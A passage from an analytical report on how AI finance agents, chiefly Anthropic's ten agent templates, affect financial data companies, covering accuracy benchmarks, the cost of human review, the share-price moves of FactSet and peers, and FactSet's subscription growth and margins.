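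In March 2026 DualEntry, which sells accounting software, tested 19 models on 101 tasks. The best, GPT-5.4, got 77.3% right (Bacudo, 2026, *GPT-5.4 tops AI accounting test but errors remain high*). Models exceeded 90% on classifying transactions and writing journal entries but did much worse on the month-end close, according to ERP News. The test covers about eight kinds of work, so each may have only a dozen or so tasks, and a single task could move a category's score by eight points. DualEntry has a commercial interest in the subject, though its *AI Accounting Benchmark* (2026) calls the test independent.

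So does Digits, another seller of accounting software. Its *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* reports that leading models classified 2,000 transactions from four businesses more accurately than outsourced accountants did. A panel of outside accountants set the correct answers. Comparing models with accountants is useful because most of the other tests measure models against a perfect answer, which a junior employee wouldn't always reach either. But classification is one of the simpler parts of bookkeeping, and the ledger reconciler and month-end closer have to do much more.

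### Why small errors matter in long tasks

If a task has 20 steps and errors in different steps are independent, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish the task without an error about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% accuracy per step, it will do so about 82% of the time. To finish 95% of tasks without an error, it would need about 99.7% accuracy per step.

Checking helps a great deal. The last column shows what happens if a check after each step catches and corrects four errors out of five:

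| Accuracy per step | Tasks with no error | Tasks with no error after checks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 67% |
| 95% | 36% | 82% |
| 99% | 82% | 96% |

In practice, errors tend to cluster, because some tasks are hard throughout and one bad input spoils everything that depends on it. Mercor publishes two scores that show this. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* explains that one is the average share of criteria an agent meets per task, and the other is the share of tasks on which it meets all of them. Gemini 3.7 Flash scores 77.1% and 71.3% on banking tasks. If each task had five criteria and errors were independent, meeting 77.1% of criteria would leave only 27% of tasks fully correct.

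The two scores also imply that the agent met only about a fifth of the criteria, on average, on the tasks it failed, so it usually did a task either completely right or mostly wrong. For a bank, this is better than the average score suggests, because more of the finished work needs no correction. But a failed valuation can look as polished as a good one, so someone still has to check them all.

A check can also make the same mistake as the agent. The ledger reconciler's critic, for instance, may misread a record in the same way as the model it is checking. If such a check caught two errors in five, the 95% agent would finish 54% of its tasks without an error, compared with 82% with the better check. A different kind of check, such as a script that confirms that the balance sheet balances, is less likely to repeat the agent's mistakes.

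Checking a claim against its source has become cheap and very reliable. In ClaimBench, a test that Vals AI released this autumn, language models classify a claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed by an extract from an annual report. They get between 99.2% and 100% of the 1,960 claims right, and the cheapest costs $1.37 per thousand. A firm could run this kind of check on every sourced statement in a research note. It would catch a misquoted number but could miss an accurate number that is irrelevant. In the Centene example, a claim about premium and service revenue would pass, because the figure is in the accounts.

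### What human review costs

All ten agents leave final approval to a person, so their value depends partly on how long that person takes. Bigeard and colleagues come closest to measuring this. Their experts took an average of 16.8 minutes, at a cost of $25.66, to answer a question themselves, but these figures don't include the time to review an answer.

Suppose an agent gets 70% of such questions right, and a reviewer finds every wrong answer and redoes it by hand. If checking takes five minutes per answer, 100 answers need 8.3 hours of checking and 8.4 hours of repairs. Doing all 100 by hand would take 28 hours, so the agent saves about 11 hours. The saving disappears if checking takes more than 11.8 minutes per answer, which is 70% of the time an expert needs to answer a question from scratch. A hurried reviewer who misses one in ten wrong answers would save more time but leave three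 wrong answers in every 100.

A reviewer can confirm a number in seconds if it links to the right line of the right filing, but otherwise has to repeat the search. A paid dataset that links to source documents could therefore be worth its price even to a bank whose agents can read filings well. Spreadsheets offer a larger potential time saving, because the alternative is five hours of work, but one wrong input among hundreds of cells is also harder to find.

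### What a firm needs to know beyond the score

Most of these tests measure whether a model can reach a known answer from available sources. Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026), who work at OpenAI and at Rogo, a company that makes AI tools for finance, argue that an answer is useful for a decision only if another analyst can audit it, which requires seeing the source, the period, the accounting definition, the assumptions and the calculation. Their benchmark, BigFinanceBench, has 928 research tasks and awards points for each of these as well as for the result.

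Complete reports are even harder to judge. *AI Financial Research Benchmarks*, a buyer's guide from AllMind, which sells research software, cites a test of whole research reports. In August, professional analysts still outscored AI on that test, by 2.84 to 2.31 on a four-point scale.

A firm also needs consistent results. An average of 70% could mean that an agent always answers the same 70% of questions correctly, or that it has a 70% chance on every question. In the first case, the firm can learn which jobs not to give it. In the second, the agent would answer only 34% of questions correctly three times in a row, so the firm couldn't rely on it to repeat a correct result.

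A test that scores only correct answers gives no credit for either a wrong figure or an admission that the figure is missing. At a bank, the wrong figure is worse because it may reach a client, while the admission takes a few minutes to deal with. A good test of the agents would give credit for correctly marking a number as unsourced or a cause as unknown.

No independent test of the ten templates appears to have been published, and the announcement included no accuracy figures for them. The templates' built-in methods and checks may make Claude more accurate than it is with Vals AI's tools. None of the benchmarks above covers the KYC screener's work.

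A firm can run its own trial on past work whose answers it already knows. If a fund gave the reconciler 300 past mismatches and it explained them all correctly, the fund could be about 95% confident that the true error rate on similar cases was below 1%. Thirty correct explanations out of 30 would show only that the rate was probably below 10%. The fund would have to repeat the trial whenever it edited the skills or moved to a new model.

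## How the shares moved, and the reasons investors gave

On 5 May investors had one accuracy score and a list of ten jobs to judge Anthropic's agents by, and FactSet's shares fell within hours. Reports of the fall range from 4% to more than 8%, partly because they describe different times of day. Two days later the shares had returned to their price before the fall.

### The fall on 5 May

Bloomberg published its figure of 8.1% at 12:09 in New York, almost four hours before the market closed. Reuters' *Le titre FactSet recule alors qu'Anthropic dévoile des agents IA* reported FactSet down 7.4% at $207.78, which implies a close of about $224.40 the day before. Barchart's *Factset Research Systems Inc (FDS)* lists the day's low as $203.43, 9.3% below that close.

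FactSet's shares probably recovered part of this fall before the close. ad-hoc-news.de's *FactSet Research, US3030751057* (2026) describes a one-day fall of 5.9% on news of AI agents but doesn't name the day. If it was 5 May, FactSet closed at about $211. Investing.com's *FactSet stock falls 4% after Anthropic unveils AI agents* reports the smallest fall, 4%. The daily change in Stock Unlock's *FDS* (2026) implies a closing price of $223.98 on 7 May, within half a dollar of the price before the announcement.

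Morningstar's shares rose as high as $170.53, dropped to $161.18 (3.9% below the previous close) and finished at $166.56, down only 0.7%, according to the daily prices in Stoculator's *Morningstar, Inc. (MORN) NASDAQ* (2026). Trading volume was twice the previous day's. The shares had already lost 10.1% on 30 April, before the agents were public. *Anthropic targets Wall Street with new AI finance agents* (2026), Bloomberg's full report as carried by ThePrint, mentions "sharp selling pressure" on S&P Global and Moody's but gives no percentages.

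The S&P 500 rose 0.8% to a record 7,259.22 that day, according to myMotherLode's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 5/5/2026* (2026), so the wider market can't explain the falls. Chip makers gained more than 4%, but software companies and stock exchanges lagged, according to FactSet's *Evening Market Recap* (2026). Those two lagging groups are the companies most like FactSet, which fell.

FactSet announced a dividend increase at 6:59 that morning, according to the list of headlines beside GlobeNewswire's *FactSet Modernizes Valuation Workflows for Private Capital Markets in Partnership with Valutico* (2026). The quarterly payment rose 5.5%, from $1.10 a share in February to the $1.16 listed in Google Finance's *Factset Research Systems Inc*. Investors may have expected the increase, but it is very unlikely to have caused the selling.

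### February's falls, and one rise

The February falls were larger, and the first of them followed a product for lawyers.

| Date | News | How the shares moved |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Anthropic's legal plugin for Claude Cowork | FactSet down 10.5%, S&P Global down at least 10%, LSEG down 13% |
| 5 February | Claude Opus 4.6, promoted partly for financial analysis | FactSet down 7.2% and Morningstar 6.2% at the close; S&P Global down 4.2% and Moody's 3.3% during trading |
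| 10 February | S&P Global's results and forecast for 2026 | S&P Global down 9.7%, Moody's down 6.8% |
| 24 February | Anthropic's finance plugins, with named partners | FactSet up about 7% in the afternoon; S&P Global also up |
| 5 May | Anthropic's ten agent templates | FactSet down 9.3% at its lowest; Morningstar down 0.7% at the close |

The legal plugin had little to do with financial data, as the Wall Street Journal noted in a report carried by Mint. Even so, 3 February was the twelfth-worst day for FactSet's shares in almost 30 years, according to TickerLeague's *FactSet (FDS)* (2026). The index company MSCI and Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, each lost more than 5%.

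Two days later Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and trading went much as it later did in May. FactSet was down 9.1% early in the afternoon (Wolf, *Anthropic's New Model Can Run Financial Analyses. Financial Data Stocks Tumble*, Barron's, 2026). It closed down 7.2% at $209.18, then rose to $220 after hours (dpa-AFX, *Aktien von Morningstar, FactSet und Co. tiefrot*, 2026).

S&P Global's fall on 10 February also had an ordinary cause. The company forecast revenue growth of 6.6% to 8.6% for 2026, down from 9% the year before, according to The Daily Upside's *S&P Global Shares Dragged by Market's "Most Bearish Possible" AI Anxieties*. Moody's also fell that day, although it had published no results and S&P's ratings revenue had grown by 8%.

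Barchart's figures show that FactSet's shares had already fallen 39% before Anthropic released the legal plugin, from a high of $474.79 in May 2025 to about $290 at the end of that year. Clients in asset management were cutting their budgets, and cheaper AI-based subscriptions were competing for what was left, according to Barchart's *Down 30% in 2026, Should You Buy the AI Dip* (2026). In December a cautious profit forecast sent the shares down 5.4% in a day.

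### Why FactSet rose as a partner in February and fell as one in May

FactSet supplied data to Claude on both days, but on 24 February the partnership itself was the news. Anthropic had developed the plugins with FactSet and others, according to ZeroHedge's *Watch Live*, and StockStory attributed the jump in FactSet's shares to a tool that brought its data into Claude. A connector already existed, but many investors seem not to have noticed it. By May investors knew about the partnership, and the news on 5 May was that Anthropic had packaged more of an analyst's work into agents and that Claude could now also draw on Fiscal AI and Financial Modeling Prep, which sell some of the same data as FactSet.

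The starting price was different too. Before its rise on 24 February, FactSet traded at about $189, only a week after its low for the year of $185. By 4 May it had climbed 19% from there. A little good news can lift a share a long way after a slump, but the share has further to fall once it has recovered.

Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax information, gained more than 11% on 24 February after its chief executive appeared on stage with Anthropic. In *Anthropic Keeps Coming for Wall Street*, O'Connell (2026), a consultant to wealth managers, takes this to mean that a data company now has to align itself publicly with Anthropic to get even one good day in the market. The events of 5 May fit this only partly. Moody's shares fell even though the company launched its own app inside Claude that day. But a company that FactSet's recap calls Fidelity (presumably Fidelity National Information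 Services, since Fidelity Investments has no listed shares) rose after announcing a new partnership with Anthropic to build AI tools for banks.

So the age of the news probably explains more than partner status does. But two days are weak evidence for a share as volatile as FactSet's, which had 21 moves of more than 5% in the year to late June, according to StockStory's *Why Is FactSet (FDS) Stock Rocketing Higher Today* (2026).

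### The case that agents turn data sellers into interchangeable suppliers

O'Connell mainly argues that Anthropic is replacing the work around the data, not the data itself. That could still hurt FactSet, whose clients stay largely because moving their models off the Workstation would be inconvenient.

Suppose an analyst works in Excel with Claude and rarely opens FactSet's Workstation. The bank would need fewer seats, so FactSet would lose some revenue at the next renewal. It would lose more because switching providers would be less of a nuisance. Under Anthropic's instructions, Claude can use figures from S&P, FactSet or Daloopa equally, so the bank can ask all three for a price at renewal. Supplying another customer costs each of them almost nothing, so each has reason to offer a low price, and FactSet could earn much less even if it kept every client.

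Investors also heard on 5 May that there might be little time to adapt. Nicholas Lin, who runs Anthropic's financial services products, said financial uses of AI were "just a few months behind" coding, where agents had already changed how people work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more cautious that day, saying that businesses adopt the technology much more slowly than it improves.

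If this explanation is right, FactSet should fall further than companies that depend on ratings and indices. On 5 February, FactSet was down 9.1% when S&P Global was down 4.2% and Moody's 3.3%. But on 3 February, S&P Global fell about as far as FactSet, and MSCI also dropped, although an AI agent can't replace a licence to run a fund on MSCI's index.

O'Connell overstates the threat when he describes Anthropic's tools as priced to win customers at $20 a month, the cost of a Claude Pro subscription, because that price doesn't include FactSet's data. He is more convincing when he says that the data companies' results had not deteriorated by May, but this is weak evidence either way. Many clients have contracts lasting several years, so any bargaining power they gained would affect revenue only later.

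### The case that agents will buy more data

The data companies reply that AI makes their data more valuable because customers can get more out of it, an argument the Wall Street Journal summarised in February. An agent can build a table of comparables overnight for 200 companies that no analyst would have had time to cover. If analysis becomes cheaper, customers could do much more of it.

The agent also needs figures that a banker can check quickly. A bank that saves on its data licence may spend the money on staff to look for wrong inputs, given how models score on comparables when they work from free filings.

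If this argument is right, ten new agents mean ten new users of data, and FactSet's shares should have risen on 5 May as they had on 24 February. But an investor could accept the argument and still sell, because little of FactSet's revenue yet rose with the number of queries, and even where customers are charged per query, the price may fall. If agents triple the number of lookups, the seller earns more only if the price of each falls by less than two-thirds.

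Both cases assume that agents will use purchased data, but they differ on whether sellers can maintain their prices once the software no longer ties customers to them. A company with data that nobody else has can do so, but this is much less certain for companies selling standardised accounts of listed companies.

### The case that investors sold a whole category

Neither argument explains why S&P Global's shares should fall by a tenth because of a legal plugin. Michael Werner, an analyst at the bank UBS, said after the first fall that the market had "cast a very broad net" and that a company could suffer for being on the periphery of a particular AI risk. The Indian outsourcing firms Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services each lost around 7% the next day. Three weeks later Scott White, a head of product at Anthropic, said that blaming one product for the market's moves was something of an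 "overreaction", according to ZeroHedge. Anthropic was courting these companies as partners, so White had good reason to play down the threat. JPMorgan's analysts, who had no such reason, also wrote that prices reflected "the most bearish possible outcome".

Selling this way can be reasonable. A fund manager who owns 15 software and data companies, and can't tell which of them AI will hurt, can reduce the risk within an hour by selling some of each. Working out how much of FactSet's revenue depends on seats takes longer. If many managers do the same, prices fall across the group, and the sounder companies recover later as buyers examine them one by one.

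The share moves in May fit this well. Morningstar made up most of its loss by the close, and FactSet took two more days to do the same. But Morningstar also gained 6.1% on 7 May, so something else may have lifted the whole group in the meantime.

The February fall is harder to explain as only a scare. According to TickerLeague, FactSet's shares had still not recovered their 3 February loss by 20 May. They were priced at about 14 times annual profit, and bargain hunters had months to correct any mistake. It seems more likely that investors sold indiscriminately in the first days, then decided on reflection that FactSet deserved part of the discount. Analysts covering FactSet were lukewarm too. On 5 May, Reuters counted three who recommended buying the shares, 12 holding them and five selling, although the median price target of $248 was 19% above the market price.

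### What an 8.1% fall implies about growth

A fall of 8.1% sounds like a serious change of mind about a company. A standard formula for valuing shares suggests otherwise:

price = D / (r − g)

D is the cash the company will pay out per share next year, r is the yearly return investors require, and g is the yearly rate at which the payout grows forever. The formula adds up all future payouts, each reduced to account for the wait. Next year's payout is worth D/(1 + r) today, the following year's is worth D(1 + g)/(1 + r)², and so on. Each term is the previous one multiplied by (1 + g)/(1 + r), so the infinite sum is D/(r − g) as long as g is smaller than r.

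With a payout of $9, a required return of 9% and expected growth of 5%, the formula gives a price of 9 ÷ (0.09 − 0.05) = $225, close to FactSet's on 4 May. An 8.1% fall takes the price to $206.78. For the formula to give that price with the same payout, the gap between required return and growth must be 9 ÷ 206.78, or 4.35%. If the required return is still 9%, a cut of 0.35 percentage points in expected growth, from 5% to 4.65%, is enough to produce the fall.

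The answer depends on how much cash counts as the payout. The dividend alone is too low, because FactSet also returns money by buying back its own shares. Its free cash flow, the money left after running and investing in the business, was about $18.70 a share, which is too high if the company keeps any of it.

| Payout counted | Share of a $224.40 price | Growth implied if r is 9% | Cut in growth that matches an 8.1% fall |
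|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend only, $4.64 | 2.1% | 6.9% | 0.18 points |
| The example, $9 | 4.0% | 5.0% | 0.35 points |
| All free cash flow, $18.70 | 8.3% | 0.7% | 0.73 points |

Even the largest of these cuts is under one percentage point, and nobody can forecast a company's growth over several decades that precisely. But the calculation assumes that the cuts last for ever. If investors instead expected growth to return to 5% after ten years, it would have to be about 1.1 points lower in each of those years to produce the same fall.

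The price would also fall by the same amount if growth stayed at 5% but investors required a return of 9.35% because the business looked riskier, or if every future payout were 8.1% smaller. A one-off loss of seats would mainly reduce the payouts, lasting price competition between data sellers would reduce growth, and general fear about AI would raise the required return. Any of the three could cause the same fall, so its size can't show which explanation is right.

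The formula is more useful for S&P Global's results day. The midpoint of the company's forecast was revenue growth of 7.6%, down from 9% the year before. If investors had been expecting another 9%, and payouts follow revenue, one weaker year would make every later payout about 1.3% smaller and should lower the share price by the same percentage. The shares fell 9.7%, so investors must have expected a longer slowdown or been selling for other reasons as well.

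### What an event study adds

Economists use event studies to estimate how much of a price movement is due to a piece of news. They measure how a share normally moves with the market, usually over several months before the event, and use this to calculate the return the share would probably have had on the day without the news. The difference between the actual return and this expected return is the abnormal return, which they compare with the share's usual daily swings.

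FactSet's abnormal return on 5 May, the part of its move that the market's move doesn't explain, can be roughly estimated from its beta. Google Finance gives a beta of 0.77, meaning that the shares tend to move by 0.77% when the market moves by 1%. The S&P 500 rose 0.81% that day, so FactSet should have gained about 0.6%. If it closed down 5.9%, its abnormal return was about −6.5%.

How unusual FactSet's fall on 5 May was depends on the period used for comparison. TickerLeague puts the standard deviation of FactSet's daily returns since 1996 at about 2.2%, which makes the fall three standard deviations. If returns followed a bell curve, a move that large would happen about once in 400 trading days. But FactSet's shares have become more volatile. They moved more than 5% on 21 days in a year, which implies a standard deviation nearer 2.9%, and a move as large as the fall would then happen about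 once in 40 days. Real share prices have more extreme days than a bell curve does, so even this second estimate overstates how rare the fall was.

Morningstar's share price move needs little explanation. If its shares normally move in step with the market, its abnormal return was about −1.5%, smaller than its typical daily move of 1.9% in either direction over the previous two months.

Software companies and exchanges did worse than the market on 5 May, so measuring FactSet against them instead of the market would give a smaller abnormal return. That comparison would be appropriate if something unrelated to Anthropic was holding back the whole group, but if the agents caused the group to lag, it would remove part of the effect it was meant to measure.

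The length of the window can greatly change the result. FactSet lost perhaps 6% over one day but 0.2% over three days. A short window keeps out unrelated news but catches any panic at its height. The date of an event can also be unclear. The Wall Street Journal placed the launch of the legal plugin in the week of the February selloff, while dpa-AFX placed it in the week before.

A proper study would also need more events than the five in the table, which people remember because prices moved. Using only those days would bias it towards finding an effect, so it should include releases that drew less attention, such as the original launch of Claude for Financial Services in July 2025. It should exclude S&P Global's results day, when both the company's forecast and fear of AI could have moved the shares. Four companies whose shares fall together also provide less evidence than four whose shares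 move independently.

With enough releases, an economist could test these explanations by comparing companies. If investors fear for the software layer, abnormal returns should be most negative at companies that earn most of their revenue from seats and software, and only slightly negative at those that depend on ratings and indices. If investors are selling the whole category, losses should be similar across companies and fade within days.

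## FactSet, whose shares fell most

If investors were selling shares in companies that make analysts' software, rather than those that provide ratings and indices, FactSet was the obvious one to sell. Nearly all its revenue comes from subscriptions to data and the software analysts use to work with it, and it has no large ratings business to cushion a loss. But its subscriptions kept growing after Anthropic's launch. By late November its share price was 44% higher than on 4 May, although its reported profit had fallen.

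### Where FactSet's products meet the agents

FactSet has products for seven of the ten jobs that Anthropic's agents do.

| Anthropic's agent | FactSet's nearest product |
|---|---|
| Pitch builder | Capital Markets Intelligence, a set of agents for bankers |
| Model builder | The Workstation, which supports millions of clients' models |
| Earnings reviewer and market researcher | The Workstation, and research agents for fund managers |
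| Meeting preparer | Adviser Intelligence, for people who manage families' money |
| Valuation reviewer | Cobalt, which tracks the companies a private fund owns |
| KYC screener | Client checks inside the Workstation, built with ComplyAdvantage |
| Ledger reconciler, month-end closer and statement auditor | No close equivalent, though a joint offering with Arcesium extends to back-office work |

Of Anthropic's ten agents, the pitch builder is the closest match to a FactSet product. A senior banker can email one of FactSet's agents and receive comparables and past deals drawn from FactSet's data, as Viswanathan explained in AllMind's *Q3 2026 FactSet Research Systems Inc Earnings Call*. FactSet launched these agents with a partner, Finster AI, and by July more than 30 of its 100 largest banking clients were trying them or planning to. FactSet therefore competes with Anthropic for bankers while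 supplying data to Claude.

FactSet's main customers, however, are fund managers and other institutional investors, who bring in almost half of ASV. Many of them rely on FactSet to measure a portfolio's performance and risk, which none of the ten agents does. Bankers, companies, stockbrokers' research teams and private capital firms together bring in less than 20%. If FactSet eventually lost a quarter of that business to agents, its ASV would fall by less than 5%.

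FactSet's connector gives Claude access to companies' financial accounts, forecasts and the other datasets described earlier, as well as share prices, executive profiles, company events and each company's revenue by country. In late June FactSet added its portfolio analytics, so an agent can now request calculations that clients used to run in FactSet's own software. FactSet can charge for these calculations, which an agent could not get from free filings. But a client whose agent requests them has less reason to open the Workstation.

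FactSet tested the connector with 45 firms before launching it in December 2025, and by July more than 450 clients had a contract or a trial. About a fifth of the people using it were new to FactSet, according to Statementdog's transcript. FactSet's data interfaces received 13 times as many calls between March and May as in the previous quarter, but ASV grew by only 1.4% over the same three months. Most clients pay a fixed subscription, so a large increase in queries adds little revenue until clients renew or move to a higher tier.

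### Growth before and after the launch

The best measure of FactSet's sales is organic ASV growth, which leaves out acquisitions, disposals and currency movements. The company's financial year ends on 31 August.

| Date | Organic ASV | Added in three months | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2025 | $2,389.6 million | $6.6 million | 5.9% |
| 28 February 2026 | $2,449.1 million | $38.0 million | 6.7% |
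| 31 May 2026 | $2,485.6 million | $35.4 million | 7.1% |
| 31 August 2026 | $2,568.2 million | about $83 million | 7.0% |

The May figure dates from less than four weeks after Anthropic's launch, so August's is the first that could reflect much of the agents' effect. Growth slipped by a tenth of a percentage point, or roughly $2 million of ASV. FactSet added about $168 million over the full year, more than the $160 million at the top of its forecast.

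Few clients were leaving. In July FactSet (2026) reported annual retention above 95% by subscription value. In February it had kept 91% of its clients by number (FactSet, 2026), so those that left were mostly small. Dealmakers, the group that includes investment banks, increased their subscriptions by 9% in the year to May, compared with 6% for institutional investors. If bankers were already replacing FactSet with agents, dealmakers' subscriptions would probably have grown more slowly than those of institutional investors.

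The number of people using FactSet also rose by 12%, to more than 247,000. A fall in users would be an early sign that agents were reducing the need for seats, but FactSet left the count out of July's list of highlights. When Shlomo Rosenbaum, an analyst at the broker Stifel, asked why, Warren said that changes in the count tend to come from many small accounts and hardly affect revenue. That is probably true, which makes the 12% rise weak evidence of FactSet's strength.

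AI can't explain all the growth. May's quarter was the fifth in a row in which ASV growth accelerated, and the run began well before FactSet launched its connector. The company had also reorganised its sales and marketing, and Viswanathan told analysts that it had achieved better price increases than a year before.

FactSet forecasts that organic ASV growth will slow to between 5.0% and 6.5% in the year to August 2027, according to RTTNews' *FactSet Reaffirms FY27 Outlook* (2026). Its forecasts have been cautious, though. It began the previous year expecting to add $100 million to $150 million in ASV, or about 4% to 6%, and ended with 7.0%. It also expects organic revenue to grow by about 6% a year until 2029, which is close to its recent pace, so management is predicting neither a collapse nor a boom in sales to agents.

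### From seats to enterprise agreements

FactSet had already reduced its direct dependence on seats by March. Between March and May, it renewed contracts for terms about 30% longer on average. Most of the value renewed was in enterprise agreements or in contracts of three years or more. (AllMind's transcript has "or" here but Statementdog's has "all", so it is unclear whether every enterprise agreement is that long.) One large global bank signed for five years and increased the data it takes.

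These agreements include a fixed subscription with a minimum commitment and set terms for using more datasets or more data. FactSet therefore keeps a predictable income and can charge more if use rises sharply. How much more it can charge depends on the use each price tier allows.

Rosenbaum asked whether FactSet had given up anything on price to get the longer terms, and whether it might regret them later. Viswanathan had earlier said that FactSet "broadly" preserved pricing, and now said it had made no price concessions. But FactSet is also adding new datasets and functions to these contracts, and a client that gets more for the same fee has received a kind of discount.

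The clients' willingness to sign counts in FactSet's favour. A bank that expected agents to make financial data much cheaper would want a short contract, so it could renegotiate soon. But even that bank might sign a long one to fix its costs before its own agents started making far more queries.

Long contracts also delay the evidence. Suppose that agents put every client in a position to demand a 15% price cut, but only when its contract ends, and that renewals are spread evenly over time. FactSet would then lose this share of its ASV:

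| Time after the agents' launch | Three-year contracts | Contracts 30% longer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| 1 year | 5.0% | 3.8% |
| 2 years | 10.0% | 7.7% |
| 3 years | 15.0% | 11.5% |
| 4 years | 15.0% | 15.0% |

August's figures came about four months after the launch. Strong new sales that quarter could have hidden a loss of 1.3% or 1.7%, so the figures don't rule out price cuts on this scale. Such cuts would be much harder to miss by May 2027. Until then, FactSet has time to build products that agents can't easily replace.

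### Do clients that buy AI products grow faster?

Viswanathan offered more direct evidence that AI helps FactSet. Between March and May, ASV grew 50% faster among clients using the company's AI products than among other clients. If the two groups were the same size, ASV would have grown by about 1.7% among AI users and 1.2% among the others over the quarter, a gap of about half a percentage point.

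The comparison also can't show that the AI products caused the difference. Suppose FactSet's expanding clients increase their spending by 12% a year and its other clients by 3%. Expanding firms have more money to try new products, so they might make up two-thirds of the clients that use AI products but only one-third of those that don't. Spending would then grow by 9% in the first group and 6% in the second, which is 50% faster, even if the AI products had no effect.

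More than 90% of FactSet's 50 largest clients use at least four of its AI products, so the comparison is probably partly between large clients and smaller ones. It is also partly circular, because paying for an AI product raises a client's ASV.

A fairer test would follow clients from before they adopted the AI products and compare them with firms of similar size and type that had not yet adopted them. It would also exclude spending on the AI products and measure whether clients bought more of everything else. Viswanathan said that they do, and that about 90% of deals involving the connector had increased the value of the contract. One of the ten largest banks doubled its data subscriptions because of AI, and a hedge fund increased its business with FactSet sixfold. These cases show that agents can increase demand for FactSet's data. But management chose the examples, and a client that adds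 a connector usually already wants more data.

Direct sales of AI products are still small. They accounted for more than 10% of ASV growth between March and May. If FactSet meant the growth in that quarter, this is about $3.5 million, or 0.14% of total ASV. Viswanathan said the contribution had been "virtually zero last year", but in September 2025 management credited generative AI products with 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points of that year's growth, according to StatementDog's *Factset Research Systems Inc (FDS) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. Growth that year was 5.7%, so AI products made up 5% to 9% of it. Unless FactSet has changed what it counts as an AI product, their share of growth has risen only modestly.

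### What the growth cost

FactSet's operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, fell from 32.2% in the year to August 2025 (FactSet, 2025) to 28.3% a year later (FactSet, 2026). Its adjusted margin, which excludes the gradual write-down of assets that came with acquisitions and costs the company regards as one-offs, fell less, from 36.3% to 34.5%.

The accounts for March to May allow a closer look. The reported margin was 6.5 percentage points lower than a year earlier:

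| Cause | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Restructuring and severance pay | 3.2 |
| One-off awards to the chief executive | 0.7 |
| Losses on currency hedging, after a gain the year before | 0.6 |
| Pay, technology, marketing and professional fees, net of revenue growth | 2.2 |
| Other items | −0.2 |
| Total | 6.5 |

AI spending accounts for part of the 2.2-point fall in margin. Excluding one-off items, FactSet's costs rose by $41 million. Warren attributed about 40% of the increase to pay, mainly bonuses for the growth in ASV, and more than a third of the rest to technology. Technology spending therefore rose by at least $8 million, or 1.3% of revenue, but that includes cybersecurity and other infrastructure as well as tokens. Tokens alone probably reduced the margin by no more than about one point. Their effect could soon grow, because FactSet's use of tokens for coding increased fivefold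 in one quarter, although a new partnership with Google Cloud gives the company a discount.

Part of the bonuses' effect on the margin is due to timing. FactSet records bonuses when it wins a subscription, but the revenue comes in over the following months, so a burst of sales lowers the margin at first.

The restructuring is less clearly a cost of AI. FactSet cut its technology staff by about 10%, and Viswanathan linked this to coding agents, which wrote 27% of the new code in the teams that used them. Warren also mentioned a drive to standardise how FactSet builds and runs its software, which might have led to some of the cuts anyway. If all the restructuring costs are attributed to AI, it accounts for as much as 4.5 of the 6.5 points. But severance is a one-off expense, and the lower wage bill should last. For the year to August 2027, FactSet forecasts a reported margin of 31% to 32%,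 most of the way back to its 2025 level.

FactSet is also saving money on data collection. It merged several processes for handling company accounts and shrank the team responsible by 5%, though AI could cut a competitor's costs in the same way.

### The sceptics and the share price

FactSet's adjusted earnings for the year, $18.01 a share, beat the company's forecast, but reported profit fell because of restructuring costs, as Holloway (2026) pointed out in *FactSet Q4 earnings beat masks GAAP profit slide*. The reported margin was 28.3%, below the 29.5% to 31.0% that FactSet was still forecasting in July. Before the market opened on 30 September, the day of the results, the shares were down 3.8% at $250.03, according to RTTNews' *FactSet Research Sees Growth In FY27* (2026).

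FactSet's shares then climbed steeply. They were at $326.37 by 10 November and $323.12 in late November, according to MarketBeat's *FactSet Research Systems Inc. (NYSE:FDS) Shares to Pay Quarterly Dividend of $1.16*. The late-November price was about 44% higher than the price the day before Anthropic's launch, which was about $224.40.

The shares rose even though reported earnings per share fell by 6%. On 4 May investors were paying about 14 times the previous year's reported earnings, and in late November they were paying 22 times. They were willing to pay more partly because they expect the restructuring costs to disappear. FactSet forecasts reported earnings of $17.00 to $17.50 a share for the current year, compared with $14.57 for the last one. But even at 19 times the forecast, the shares are priced for a business that lasts. Investors seem to have become much less afraid that agents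 will replace FactSet.

Most analysts have not followed them. MarketBeat counts six who recommend selling the shares, ten who recommend holding and three who recommend buying, almost the same balance as on 5 May. Their average price target of $284.93 is 12% below the late November price. Barclays and Wells Fargo raised their targets in November, to $305 and $290, but still advise investors to hold less FactSet than its weight in the market.

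MarketBeat doesn't give reasons for these ratings, but on the July call analysts asked more about margins, pricing and contracts than about whether Claude would replace the Workstation. Jason Haas of Wells Fargo calculated that FactSet's forecast required the adjusted margin to hold steady in the final quarter after its fall in the spring, and asked how the company would achieve that. The full-year figures imply that the margin instead fell by about another point, to roughly 33%.

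Adjusted earnings per share rose by 6.1% between March and May, but adjusted profit was flat at $164 million. Earnings per share rose because FactSet bought back its own shares, which left fewer of them to divide the profit among. It spent $203 million on this during the quarter, at an average of $219.21 a share. Fear of AI had lowered the share price, and at November's prices the same money would buy back about a third fewer shares.

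A sceptic can therefore accept that clients are staying and still think the shares too expensive. FactSet is spending more to win each new subscription, it forecasts slower growth, and many of its clients have not renegotiated their contracts since agents became available. But sceptics have already waited some time to be proved right. ASV growth has stayed at around 7%, and the margin should recover if the cost cuts work as planned.

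FactSet's next results, for the three months to 30 November, are due on 17 December, and analysts expect revenue to have grown by 5.9%, according to finanzen.net's *Erste Schätzungen* (2026). Annual ASV growth could rise regardless of any effect from the agents, because FactSet added only $6.6 million of ASV in the same quarter of 2025. Adding even $25 million this time would lift annual growth to between 7.5% and 8%.

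## S&P Global, which may part with Capital IQ

S&P Global's Capital IQ provides company data and software for using it, and competes with FactSet for many bankers and fund managers. Unlike FactSet, S&P Global earns most of its profit from other businesses, namely credit ratings, indices and energy price data. On 27 October 2026 it announced a strategic review of Capital IQ and related data businesses, which it may separate from the rest of the company (S&P Global, 2026).

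### Results by division

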